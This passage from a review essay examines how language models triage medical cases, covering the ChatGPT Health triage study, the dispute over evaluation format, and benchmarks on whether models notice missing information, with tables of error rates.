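*AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of getting advice from the same 12 models. In one, the model chose among four levels of urgency, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department immediately. In the other, it replied in ordinary conversation, and GPT-4.1 judged which level the reply conveyed. Both used the same 527 cases, each with a single clear level, so only the form of the answer changed.

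When choosing a triage level, nine of the 12 models over-triaged more often than they under-triaged, but in conversation all 12 under-triaged more often. When a model's two answers differed, the conversational one was less urgent 91% of the time on average. A common failure in emergencies was to start with milder advice, such as contacting a doctor, and only later mention the reasons for going to an emergency department.

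About half of the cases were emergencies, which a model can under-triage but not over-triage. A fairer comparison divides each kind of error by the number of cases where it was possible (265 for over-triage and 450 for under-triage). By this measure, Claude Opus 4.7 still leans strongly toward under-triage in conversation, with an over-triage rate of about 5% and an under-triage rate of 30%. The lean almost disappears for Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose rates there are both about 16%.

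Committing too early cannot fully explain these results. The cases gave enough information to determine the level of urgency, so the models did not need to ask anything, yet their conversational advice was milder. A model may therefore lean toward reassurance because of how it phrases advice, even when it has enough information.

In the triage task in *BayesBench*, the direction of the models' errors changed with model size. Samanta and colleagues took 100 cases, spread evenly across the levels "emergency", "urgent", "observation" and "routine", and revealed each patient's symptoms in five to eight steps. They measured the probability each model gave to each level. When patients described their symptoms plainly, the models recognised nearly all emergencies by the end but misjudged 54–95% of the "urgent" cases, often as emergencies. Smaller models tended to raise "observation" cases to "urgent",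 while larger ones tended to lower them to "routine". The models had received all the symptoms by then, so these errors do not come from missing facts.

Samanta and colleagues also compared models that only received the symptoms with models that replied to a simulated patient after each one. Replying lowered the probability that five of the seven models gave to the correct level by 5 to 17 percentage points, and made no clear difference in the two largest. This shows that conversation made the five models' estimates worse, but not that it made them more reassuring.

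A similar experiment outside medicine did find that models leaned toward reassurance when they had little information and were talking with the person concerned. Samanta and colleagues used 100 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Models that talked with a simulated version of the poster rated the poster as less likely to be at fault than models that only read the same facts. The difference was largest early on, when the poster had given mostly background, and it shrank in the larger models as more evidence arrived. The experiment tested older models on social blame, so it offers only limited support for the same effect in medical advice.

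### Partial records and complete ones

Two logical reasoning tests examine how models interpret something a record does not mention. A person not named on a passenger list is not on the flight if the list is complete, but may be if it is partial.

*When Absence Is Evidence* (2026) reports that three models, when given no special guidance, made the mistake of answering "no" on incomplete evidence more often than the mistake of staying unsure when the evidence was complete. The first mistake resembles treating an unmentioned symptom as absent, which Sivanathan and colleagues described, and it can likewise lead to either reassurance or alarm. Encouraging the models to abstain reduced their unjustified answers but made them unsure more often when the evidence was complete.

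Models can also fail to commit when they should. In *ClosureBench* (2026), DeepSeek Pro did not accept 14.5% of the negative conclusions that a complete source justified. When models acted as agents, the same mistake led them to request information they did not need. Gemini Pro may have made a similar mistake in triage, so committing too early is common but not universal.

### Whether an early referral is as bad as early reassurance

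Hua and colleagues treat premature reassurance and premature referral as errors because both end the search for information. A person who has been reassured may not mention the symptom that matters, and a person sent to a clinic may never be asked the question that would have shown that rest was enough. Clinic staff can still ask the missing question, while a person resting at home may have nobody to ask it. Excessive caution has drawbacks, but an early referral usually leaves another chance to find the problem.

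That chance helps only if the referral comes soon enough. In the *CARE-BENCH* rounds that called for urgent care, the most common error by models given the instruction was to recommend a non-urgent visit.

Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, use a different standard for premature closure, the medical term for premature commitment. They count a model as avoiding it if the model sends a possibly urgent case for care. They tested five models on conversations from HealthBench, which physicians had labelled and written scoring criteria for. On 181 vague questions with no obvious sign of danger, a model failed if it answered directly without asking a clarifying question, and the average failure rate was 81%. On 180 vague questions that might be urgent, a model failed if it gave advice without appropriate escalation, and the average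 failure rate was 19%.

The two rates measure different things, so they do not show that models ask more questions when a message sounds serious. A model could pass every urgent question by sending the person to hospital without asking anything. The results do suggest that models respond to signs of danger in the message but seldom check for signs the person left out. Committing too early is most likely to lead to false reassurance when such a sign is missing, as with the woman who did not mention that her headache peaked within seconds.

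However, a direct answer to a harmless-sounding question isn't always reassuring. When a patient described recurrent hand tremors, Grok 3 listed possible causes in detail, gave interim advice and recommended follow-up care. The rates may also be higher than in ordinary use, because Handler and colleagues told the models to give a "clear, direct" response. When they added an instruction to recommend immediate care for possible emergencies and to express uncertainty, failures fell by only 4 to 8 percentage points across the 861 HealthBench conversations they used.

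Human staff also over-triage more often than they under-triage. *ELICITED* (Zhu, Shi and Zhou, 2026) cites a study of more than five million emergency department visits in which staff assigned the wrong level of urgency in 32.2%. Only 3.3% of visits were under-triaged, so over-triage was almost nine times as common. This is partly because most visitors are not critically ill, which leaves more opportunities for over-triage. Still, a model that made equal numbers of both errors on the same patients would be less cautious than the staff, even though its errors would appear balanced.

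## The ChatGPT Health triage test and the dispute over what it measured

The way researchers test a model can make it look more reassuring, or more alarmist, than it is in ordinary use. The most widely reported study of AI triage tested ChatGPT Health, a health feature that OpenAI added to its chatbot in January 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, reported that the feature under-triaged 52% of emergencies and over-triaged 64.8% of cases suited to home care. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, objected that the emergency figure depends heavily on how the researchers asked for an answer. When they gave the same emergencies to six other models, the under-triage rate was 17%, 50% or 21%, depending on the wording of the message and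 the form of the answer.

### How the test worked

Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote 30 medical scenarios in two versions each. One version gave only the patient's symptoms and history, and the other added objective data such as laboratory results, vital signs and examination findings. They then varied the patient's race and sex, whether the patient faced an obstacle to care such as having no insurance, and whether the prompt included a remark such as "My friend said it's nothing serious". They tested each of the 60 cases under 16 conditions and collected the 960 responses through the ChatGPT Health website from 9 to 11 January, within days of the launch.

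Ramaswamy and colleagues' study required ChatGPT Health to answer with one of four letters: A for monitoring at home, B for seeing a doctor in the next few weeks, C for seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours, and D for going to the emergency room now. The model also gave a short explanation, but the study scored only the letter. The prompt, reproduced in the supplement, ends with an instruction to choose a letter even if the model would normally ask clarifying questions. The model therefore got no credit for asking a question or giving a conditional answer.

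Three physicians on the team used clinical guidelines to set the correct level for each case. They chose a single level for 30 cases and accepted either of two neighbouring levels for the other 30. The headline figures come from the cases with a single correct level.

| Correct level | Cases | Responses | Under-triaged | Over-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: monitor at home | 8 | 128 | not possible | 83 (64.8%) |
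| B: doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 8 (6.2%) | 1 (0.8%) |
| C: doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 2 (1.2%) | 35 (21.9%) |
| D: emergency room now | 4 | 64 | 33 (51.6%) | not possible |

The errors cluster at the two ends of the scale, where only one kind of error is possible. Ramaswamy and colleagues attribute this to central-tendency bias, a tendency to choose answers near the middle. Such a model will send people with sore throats to a doctor and tell some people with emergencies to wait a day, even if it has no general bias toward reassurance. Across all 480 responses in the table, ChatGPT Health over-triaged in 29% of those where over-triage was possible and under-triaged in 12%.

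In all 33 emergency errors, ChatGPT Health told the patient to see a doctor within 24–48 hours. That delay could be fatal for a patient who needs an emergency department, but the advice was less extreme than telling an ill person that nothing is wrong and they can stay at home.

### Four cases behind the 52%

The 64 emergency responses came from only two scenarios, each presented with and without objective data. One was an asthma attack, and the other was diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood that mostly affects people with type 1 diabetes. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. Race, sex and obstacles to care had no significant effect on the answers, so the 16 responses to each of the four cases were close to repeats of one question. An anonymous reviewer argues in the study's *Peer Review File* (2026) that, for this reason, the researchers had not really tested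 the model 960 times.

After an earlier comment from the same reviewer, Ramaswamy and colleagues tested four textbook emergencies: stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health chose the emergency room in all 128 responses. Adding these to the original 64 would lower the under-triage rate from 52% to 17%. The two sets can't be pooled with confidence, because the team ran the extra cases on 27 January, when OpenAI may already have updated the model. Even so, the under-triage rate clearly depends on which emergencies the researchers choose.

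Physicians also disagree about the asthma case. The patient has been wheezing for 12 hours and has used a rescue inhaler four times with only partial relief. In the version with objective data, he can blow out air at only 62% of his personal best, and his blood carbon dioxide is slightly raised. Ramaswamy and colleagues, citing asthma guidelines, consider these findings signs of approaching respiratory failure. ChatGPT Health often noted the warning signs but gave more weight to his ability to speak in full sentences. Mount Sinai's press release, *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), described this kind of answer as recognising the danger and still reassuring the patient.

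The physician who reviewed cases for Fraile Navarro and colleagues disagreed that this patient had to go to an emergency department immediately. Three other physicians had agreed that the patient did, and all four helped write the papers concerned. If the three are right, ChatGPT Health gave dangerous advice in 28 of 32 asthma responses. Those responses account for most of the 52%, which would fall by more than half if the reviewer is right.

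### Remarks that play down the symptoms

The study's abstract reports that advice was more likely to shift when family or friends minimised the symptoms (odds ratio 11.7), and that most shifts were toward less urgent care. Digital Health Insights wrote that friends and family "easily persuaded" the model. The underlying numbers are much less one-sided than these descriptions suggest.

The odds ratio comes only from the 30 cases with two acceptable triage levels. ChatGPT Health departed from its usual answer in 32 of 240 responses when the prompt included a remark and in 8 of 240 when it did not. After adjusting for differences between cases, the odds of a change were 11.7 times as high with the remark. But the odds ratio counts changes in both directions, and some of the remarks raised false alarms instead of offering false reassurance. Of the 40 changes, 21 were toward less urgent care.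 In 30 of the 32 responses that changed with a remark, the new answer was still one the physicians accepted.

In the urgent and emergency cases with a single correct triage level, under-triage was slightly less common with a remark (13.4%) than without one (17.9%), but the difference was not statistically significant. The test therefore provides little evidence that ChatGPT Health becomes falsely reassuring when a patient plays down an emergency.

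Fraile Navarro and colleagues found a much larger effect in another model, Claude Opus 4.6, when they gave it the original prompts for the two emergencies without objective data. It chose the emergency room for ketoacidosis in all eight prompts without a remark, but in only one of eight with a remark. For asthma, the figures were five of eight and two of eight. GPT-5.2 chose the emergency room every time. Remarks may therefore strongly affect some models' answers, though two scenarios are too few to show how common this is.

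### Changing the form of the answer

Fraile Navarro and colleagues carried out two studies. In the first, released in March 2026, they tested five models on 17 scenarios that language models had written under a physician's direction. They compared an exam-style prompt with messages that were in a patient's own words and contained no instructions about the answer. Accuracy rose from 63.6% with the exam-style prompt to 70.1% with the patient-style messages.

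They then varied only the answer format, using one asthma case. When the models had to choose a lettered answer, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 attempts, Gemini 3 Flash in 6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none. When they could answer in their own words, all three recommended it in 25 of 25. Two Claude models got every attempt right in both formats. At that point, the evidence suggested that forced choices made some models look more dangerous than they were.

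The second study, which the researchers added in October 2026, reversed part of this conclusion. It tested six models on the original 60 cases, without remarks or obstacles to care. The researchers rewrote each case as a patient's message without changing the facts, and a physician checked the rewrites. This let them vary the wording and the form of the answer separately. Accuracy was 81.8% with the original prompt and 78.7% when models answered the patient's message in free text. It was highest, at 84.4%, when models had to answer the same message with a single letter.

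Fraile Navarro and colleagues now say the evidence does not support their earlier claim that natural conversation generally "rescues" triage. They note that some messages in the first study left out measurements, and that the comparison changed the background instructions and the answer format at the same time. They also narrowed the paper's title, which originally attributed the failures to the test's format rather than the models' ability.

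The emergency cases show how much the format matters. The table gives the share of answers that ranked below D. For free-text answers, the figures are averages based on labels from two language models acting as judges.

| Test | Ketoacidosis, with data | Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | Asthma, with data | Asthma, symptoms only | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six models, original prompt, letter | 0% | 0% | 0% | 67% | 17% |
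| Six models, original wording, free text | 0% | 50% | 8% | 83% | 35% |
| Six models, patient's wording, free text | 0% | 63% | 38% | 100% | 50% |
| Six models, patient's wording, letter | 0% | 0% | 0% | 83% | 21% |
| ChatGPT Health, original test, letter | 31% | 0% | 81% | 94% | 52% |

The 50% in free text and the 52% for ChatGPT Health are almost equal but come from different errors. ChatGPT Health did worse on ketoacidosis when it had the laboratory results, while the six models missed ketoacidosis only when they lacked those results.

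The six models' 17% also can't be compared directly with ChatGPT Health's 52%, because the 52% covers 16 variations of each case and the replication used only one. On those four prompts, ChatGPT Health missed one emergency, or 25%.

A companion study, *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026), tested the format effect on the same 60 cases in three smaller models whose internal workings can be inspected. Answering in free text instead of with a letter raised accuracy by 16.7 percentage points in the smallest model, Gemma 3 4B. It lowered accuracy by 10 points in Gemma 3 12B and by 6.7 points in Qwen3-8B, though the Qwen difference could be due to chance.

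The format also changed the direction of the errors. Gemma 3 4B under-triaged 20 cases and over-triaged 7 when it chose a letter, but under-triaged 5 and over-triaged 8 in free text. Much of this change seems to come from the layout of the options. When the researchers shuffled which letter stood for which recommendation, the model's accuracy with letters rose from 55.0% to 69.8%, close to its 71.7% in free text. A test with only the original layout would have suggested that this model tends to err toward reassurance.

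To find out where the difference arises, the researchers trained simple classifiers to tell from a model's internal activity whether a case might need emergency care. The classifiers separated these cases from the rest almost perfectly in both formats while the models processed the case description, but did worse at the start of the answer, and in Qwen no better than chance. This suggests that the format affects how a model selects its answer more than how it represents the case. The evidence is only correlational, because altering internal features linked to the format in Gemma 3 4B changed at most two of its 60 answers.

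### When same-day advice counts as a miss

The free-text answers behind the 50% figure were more cautious than the word "miss" suggests. Two judges each labelled 48 answers. Of the 96 labels, 48 were below D, and all of those were C.

When the ketoacidosis case included no objective data, the model's typical answer was that this looked like ketoacidosis and that the patient should check their glucose and ketones now and be seen today, or go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they could not check. The researchers had told the judges to score the main recommendation and ignore the contingencies. "Be seen today" falls between C ("within 24–48 hours") and "go to the ER now", but the scale has no level there, so the judges often chose C.

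This patient would probably have gone to hospital if he had followed the whole answer. In the version with objective data, his glucose is 320, and one reply in the study gave 250 as the threshold for emergency care. If he couldn't measure it, the advice was to go anyway. The risk is that he reads only "be seen today", or waits for an appointment before checking his glucose. The C label is the same whether he follows the whole plan or stops at the first sentence.

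The asthma answers are harder to defend on these grounds. Models told the patient to be seen within hours at an urgent care clinic or an emergency department, leaving someone whose inhaler isn't working well to choose between them. The reviewing physician examined two answers to the emergency cases that lacked objective data and judged that C was the correct label and appropriate, safe advice.

Such answers were common across all 60 cases. Fraile Navarro and colleagues searched the 720 free-text replies for characteristic phrases and found that 60% made more urgent care conditional on something the model did not know. For the emergencies, 34 of 48 replies did so. The model asked the patient at least one direct question in 37% of all replies, ranging from 17% for Claude Opus to 52% for Gemini 3 Flash. The overall rate is higher than in Hua and colleagues' test, which did not count questions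 in replies that also recommended care. A phrase search is a rough measure and cannot show whether the conditions were the right ones.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues describe the free-text and letter answers as "identical advice" that receives different scores. Their experiment cannot establish this, as they acknowledge elsewhere in the paper. The models produced a new answer for each format, so the advice may have been milder in free text. Linzmayer and colleagues' finding that models gave milder advice in conversation makes this more plausible. The scoring probably exaggerates the number of missed emergencies, but the models may also give less urgent advice when they write in full sentences.

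### The same cases with and without objective data

Both teams compared cases that included objective data with versions that left it out. These comparisons are the most direct evidence in the dispute on whether missing context makes models more reassuring, but they give opposite results.

The ChatGPT Health counts below come from adding up the published rates for cases with a single correct level. The six models' counts cover all 60 cases in free text, with two judges' labels for each answer. Each percentage uses only the responses or labels where that kind of error was possible.

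| | Under-triage | Over-triage |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Health, with data | 21 (12%) | 32 (15%) |
| ChatGPT Health, without data | 22 (13%) | 87 (42%) |
| Six models, with data | 34 (6%) | 76 (20%) |
| Six models, without data | 103 (17%) | 94 (24%) |

When the data were missing, under-triage tripled among the six models while over-triage rose by about a quarter, as one would expect if missing context pushes models toward reassurance. Although the models became less cautious, they still over-triaged more often than they under-triaged where each error was possible, so their errors did not lean toward reassurance overall. In ChatGPT Health, under-triage barely changed without the data, and over-triage almost tripled.

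Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that if ChatGPT Health misses half of emergencies with clean information, it is unlikely to do better with incomplete messages from real users. Their comparison doesn't support this for emergencies. ChatGPT Health under-triaged in 18 of 32 emergency responses with the data and 15 of 32 without, a difference too small to mean much.

The most serious problem with both comparisons is that the researchers removed the data but kept the original urgency labels. In one scenario, the patient has a sore throat and the correct answer is home care. When the prompt included a negative test for strep, a bacterial infection, ChatGPT Health recommended home care in all 16 responses. Without the test result, it advised seeing a doctor in 13 of 16, often because strep was still possible. The researchers counted these 13 responses as over-triage, though seeing a doctor for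 a strep test is reasonable advice for someone who hasn't had one.

Leaving out test results can also make an emergency look less urgent. The asthma patient's raised carbon dioxide helps justify the emergency label, so a model that does not receive the reading has less reason to choose D. Even a model that weighed the evidence perfectly would therefore give more moderate advice in both scenarios, and the researchers would record one error in each direction. The overall balance of errors would depend partly on whether the removed results were mostly normal or mostly alarming.

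Keeping the label still makes sense for measuring harm, because the patient is just as ill whether or not the model has the test result. But the label cannot be used to judge whether the model responded badly to the missing result, since even the best possible answer would sometimes count as wrong.

The two disputed emergencies, asthma and ketoacidosis, account for a large share of the errors. They make up 39 of the six models' 103 under-triage labels without data, and 9 of the 34 with data. Leaving them out reduces the totals to 64 and 25, so there are still more than twice as many under-triage labels without data.

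The scoring of conditional answers may account for some of the rest. Without a glucose reading, a model can reasonably answer "go to the emergency department if your glucose is high", but the judges score the milder recommendation that comes first. Missing data would therefore produce more under-triage labels without necessarily reassuring more patients. ChatGPT Health chose its own letter, which could help explain why its under-triage did not rise. But the models also differed, so comparing the two studies cannot isolate the cause.

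More information can also lead to false reassurance. ChatGPT Health under-triaged ketoacidosis in 5 of 16 responses when it was given laboratory results and in none when it was not. It sometimes cited the patient's normal potassium and kidney function as reassuring, although the other results already met the definition of an emergency. In a case involving suicidal thoughts, a banner with a crisis line appeared in all 16 responses without laboratory results and in none of the 16 with normal results, which had no bearing on the risk of suicide. The pattern did not hold across other cases, and in one the banner appeared more often with the results than without.

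### Replies to the criticism

OpenAI objected to the original study on grounds similar to those of Fraile Navarro and colleagues. Brianna Bower, a spokesperson, told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". According to Medical Economics, the company said it built the chatbot for conversations in which patients can answer follow-up questions. A spokesperson also told Gizmodo that such questions can change the risk assessment. That is plausible, but neither study measured how often it happens.

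Ramaswamy and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply to Fraile Navarro and colleagues, but they answered some of the same objections during peer review, when a reviewer called the prompts unrepresentative and suggested free-text answers. They defended single-letter answers as a way to record results consistently without interpreting each reply, and added the lack of "hedged, multicontingency advice" to the paper's limitations. They acknowledged the small number of emergencies but maintained that the failures were unambiguous and could harm patients. Girish Nadkarni, the senior author, told Healthcare Brew that people will use such tools for triage whatever their intended purpose, so researchers need to find out where they fail.

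The critics' evidence also has a large gap, because they never tested ChatGPT Health, which was not available in their region. They instead tested general models through developers' interfaces. According to Ramaswamy and colleagues' log, ChatGPT Health ran on GPT-5-mini, a smaller model than the leading ones the critics chose. GPT-5-mini often under-triaged emergencies in Auger and Scott's headache simulation, so ChatGPT Health's errors may reflect a weaker model as well as the test's format.

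Fraile Navarro and colleagues list other limits. The two judges disagreed on 11.5% of free-text answers. A single physician reviewed only 23 answers, which the team had chosen to include difficult cases. The physician considered 20 of them safe, but often disagreed with the original urgency labels. The main statistical tests also treat answers to the same scenario as independent, which can make differences look more certain than they are. In both teams' tests, the model had to give its advice after one message. Fraile Navarro and colleagues say the most important missing experiment is one in which models can ask questions and receive scripted answers.

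Later results suggest that under-triage persists in newer models, at rates well below 52%. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports a test on patients' questions about breathing problems, the area where ChatGPT Health made most of its emergency errors. Among 50 high-risk responses from each model, the under-triage rate was 8% for ChatGPT-5.5, 16% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 22% for Grok 4.1. The cases and scoring differed from those in the ChatGPT Health test, so these rates do not measure how much ChatGPT Health has improved. OpenAI has also changed the product since the January test. By July 2026, it had announced Health in ChatGPT, which CBS News' *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?* (2026) describes as a dedicated space for sharing medical records.

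## Whether models notice that information is missing

Fraile Navarro and colleagues want a triage test in which models can ask questions, but asking helps only if a model can identify what is missing. A model that answers too soon may not have noticed the gap, or may have noticed it and answered anyway. An instruction to ask questions might be enough for a model that noticed, but one that didn't needs help finding the gap, such as a list of danger signs to check. In *CARE-BENCH*, models told to ask still usually failed to do so when they should have, so reluctance to ask probably isn't the whole explanation.

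### Recognising ambiguity and answering anyway

In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models 1,000 factual questions from a public dataset that labels 575 of them ambiguous. A typical ambiguous question is "Who played Annie?", which has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions. In one test, the models answered the questions. In another, they judged whether each question was ambiguous, using a prompt that described the signs of ambiguity. The models, which include GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now several generations old.

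| Model | Called ambiguous: ambiguous questions | Called ambiguous: clear questions | Asked for clarification: ambiguous questions | Asked for clarification: clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
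| Average of all ten | 61.9% | 49.4% | 1.2% | 0.9% |

The models recognised most of the ambiguous questions when asked to judge them, but almost never asked for clarification when told to answer them. Su and Cardie conclude that models can recognise ambiguity even when their answers don't show it, and suspect that training rewards direct answers.

It may be too strong to say that the models know when a question is ambiguous. They also called about half of the clear questions ambiguous, a rate only 12 percentage points lower than for the ambiguous ones. GPT-4o found ambiguity in almost every question when the prompt told it to look, which is weak evidence that it had noticed anything about a particular question. Some of these false alarms may be reasonable, because the dataset's labels take into account Wikipedia passages that the models did not have in this test. Even when models correctly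 called a question ambiguous, their reasons often differed from those of human annotators. The models more often said that several people or things shared a name, and less often that the question left its scope open.

Su and Cardie then repeated both tests with the Wikipedia passages, and the models became somewhat better at telling clear questions from ambiguous ones. The share of clear questions they called ambiguous fell to 38.5% on average, while the share for ambiguous questions barely changed, at 59.1%. But the models asked for clarification even less often, for only 0.4% of the ambiguous questions. The passages raised accuracy on these questions from about 46% to 55%, which gave the models more reason to answer. However, a model cannot learn from a document about the films which version of *Annie* the user has in mind.

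### Removing what a question refers to

Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, measured how much a missing detail harms models' answers by asking five open-weight models 142 factual questions with and without the detail. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?", and the correct answer stayed the same.

In the table, the error rates count only the questions that a model tried to answer.

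| Model | Sought clarification or declined, detail removed | Error rate, full question | Error rate, detail removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 33.1% | 41.7% | 60.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 32.4% | 38.6% | 50.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 31.7% | 40.0% | 55.7% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | 35.9% | 34.5% | 50.5% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 35.2% | 40.7% | 43.5% |
| All five | 33.7% | 39.1% | 52.0% |

All five models asked for clarification about a third of the time and guessed the rest. Because they answered fewer questions, their wrong answers fell from 38.5% to 34.5% of all prompts. Correct answers fell much more, from 59.9% to 31.8%. In the 469 cases where the models answered both with and without the detail, removing it turned a correct answer into a wrong one 97 times and a wrong answer into a correct one 20 times.

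Models rarely indicated that an answer was a guess. They hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers to the incomplete questions and 22.3% of their wrong answers to the full ones, a difference that could be due to chance. They stated an assumption or noted that context was missing in only 27 of their 471 attempted answers to incomplete questions. A phrase such as "assuming you mean Geronimo" lets readers correct the assumption, which they would have no reason to question if they saw only the name of a tribe.

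These models asked for clarification far more often than Su and Cardie's. They were newer and had different prompts, but the questions probably contributed to the difference too. "This chief" plainly refers to someone the user has not named, whereas "Who played Annie?" reads as a complete question. "I feel dizzy. What should I do?" also reads as complete, which suggests that gaps in health messages are often harder to notice.

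Sadi and colleagues may have discouraged the models from asking for clarification by telling them to answer concisely and using the lowest available reasoning settings. Fourteen test questions were also unanswerable in their full form because they referred to answer options that the models did not receive. The increase in the error rate was similar with these questions excluded, from 34.1% to 48.8%. The team made a larger correction to the scoring, relabelling 247 replies after noticing that both human raters had marked many requests for clarification as wrong answers.

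### When missing facts can change the answer

A model that notices every gap would still need to identify which ones matter. Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues (2026), in *When to Stop Asking*, calculate this using clinical scores, which add up points for a patient's risk factors and recommend action above a threshold, θ. Sₘᵢₙ is the patient's lowest possible total, with every missing fact given its fewest possible points, and Sₘₐₓ is the highest.

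- The case is determinable if Sₘᵢₙ ≥ θ or Sₘₐₓ < θ.
- The case is open if Sₘᵢₙ < θ ≤ Sₘₐₓ.

Their main example is CHADS₂, a score for stroke risk in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. It gives one point each for congestive heart failure, high blood pressure, an age of 75 or over, and diabetes, and two points for a previous stroke or transient ischaemic attack. A total of 2 or more means the patient is at high risk and needs drugs to prevent blood clots.

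| Patient | Known facts | Missing facts | Possible total | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Aged 80, heart failure, no diabetes | Blood pressure, previous stroke | 2–5 | Determinable |
| B | High blood pressure, no heart failure, no diabetes | Age, previous stroke | 1–4 | Open |
| B, with age added | As above, and aged 68 | Previous stroke | 1–3 | Open |

Patient A already has two points, so no further answer can change the advice. Patient B has one point and may or may not need treatment. Learning that B is 68 rules out one possible point, but a previous stroke would still raise the total to 3. The advice can therefore be determined for A but not for B, even though A has two missing facts and B now has only one.

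With this formula, reassurance needs more information than a warning because the threshold for high risk is low. A previous stroke alone places someone in the high-risk group. A low-risk result requires at least four of the five facts, because the patient must have no previous stroke and no more than one of the other risk factors can be present or unknown. A high threshold can reverse this. The Alvarado score for appendicitis has a maximum of 10 points and a threshold of 7, so ruling out any four points is enough to show that the total will fall short, while reaching the threshold takes seven.

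### Filling in missing facts

The same team had already tested whether models could recognise when a case can be decided from the information given. For *ClinDet-Bench*, Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues (2026) wrote 94 cases using 16 clinical scores and gave them to eight models. Each model could answer that the patient met the criterion, that the patient did not, or that it could not determine which. The researchers tested each model only on scores it had explained correctly, so few of its mistakes can be due to not knowing the rules.

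With complete information, the models were right at least 93% of the time. When information was missing but the answer could still be determined, they were right 80–100% of the time. When the missing information left the answer open, accuracy fell to between 11% for GPT-5.2 and 64% for Llama 4 Maverick, mostly because models gave a definite answer anyway.

The researchers also tried a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning and encouraged models to say when they could not determine the answer. Accuracy on open cases rose to between 43% and 86%. Llama 4 Maverick reached the highest figure, but its accuracy on determinable cases fell from 81% to 62%, so part of its gain came from declining to answer more often in general. Watanabe and colleagues found the same trade-off overall across models and prompts. But Gemini 3 Pro improved from 43% to 67% on open cases and still got every determinable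 case right.

A physician examined 125 errors from the versions of the test that asked for step-by-step reasoning. In 102 of them, the model assumed a plausible value for a missing fact and reached a conclusion from it. Treating unmentioned symptoms as absent is one form of this error, but an assumed value can also make a patient look more ill. In another 18, the model withheld an answer or chose the more serious conclusion because information was missing.

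These models could explain a score and apply it to a complete case, but they often did not check whether another possible value would change the result. Asking them to review their own answers did not help, since on open cases the answers they judged correct were no more accurate than their answers overall.

### The pull of one more relevant fact

In *ClinDet-Bench*, the open cases usually contained fewer facts than the determinable ones, so a model could do fairly well by counting facts. To separate the number of facts from their importance, each question in *When to Stop Asking* pairs a determinable case with an open case that uses the same score and has the same number of missing facts, as with patients A and B. The model must choose the case with enough information for a conclusion, and guessing would be wrong half the time.

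Watanabe and colleagues built 120 such pairs. They then added one relevant fact, such as patient B's age, to one of the cases without changing which case was determinable. If the extra fact merely confuses the models, errors should rise equally whichever case receives it. If models use the number of facts as a cue, errors should rise when the fact goes to the open case and fall when it goes to the determinable one. The last column gives the difference between those two error rates, which measures how strongly the models tend to pick the case with more facts.

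| Model | Reasoning | Error rate, original pairs | Fact added to determinable case | Fact added to open case | Pull (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | None | 34.2% | 23.3% | 52.5% | 29.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | Maximum | 1.7% | 1.7% | 5.0% | 3.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | None | 42.5% | 35.8% | 52.5% | 16.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | High | 12.5% | 4.2% | 23.3% | 19.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | None | 34.2% | 22.5% | 49.2% | 26.7 |
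| Qwen3.5-27B | On | 10.0% | 5.0% | 24.2% | 19.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | None | 37.5% | 35.0% | 43.3% | 8.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | On | 16.7% | 10.0% | 23.3% | 13.3 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | None | 37.5% | 36.7% | 50.8% | 14.2 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | On | 20.0% | 10.8% | 29.2% | 18.3 |

Reasoning greatly reduced errors on the original pairs. GPT-5.5's error rate fell from 34% to 2%, and its remaining pull was four pairs out of 120, which could be due to chance. The pull in the other four models was still 13 to 19 points with reasoning, and in three of them it was slightly larger than without reasoning, even though they made fewer errors overall.

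The length of the description does not explain this effect. The researchers also added irrelevant sentences of about the same length, such as "Family history included maternal osteoarthritis." Without reasoning, every model became less likely to choose the longer case, but this change mostly disappeared with reasoning. Removing irrelevant text from a model's input would therefore not stop it from being swayed by the number of relevant facts.

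In a conversation, this bias could make a model stop asking questions because it has collected many facts, even if it lacks the decisive one. The woman with the sudden headache might give her age, the location of the pain, her medicines and her history of migraine. Her account would look thorough even if she left out that the pain peaked within seconds. The same bias could make a model keep questioning someone whose first message already shows that they need an ambulance. Neither error always leads to a reassuring answer, so the result fits premature commitment better than a general tendency to say that nothing is wrong.

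Watanabe and colleagues have not yet tested this in conversation. Their models chose between two short, artificial cases and were told that the score could be determined in exactly one. A person asking for advice gives the model no second case to compare. The prompt also named the score without listing its rules or explaining how to check the possible totals. Explaining that procedure would probably reduce the bias, since examples of it improved judgements in the team's earlier work.

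### Finding the particular gap

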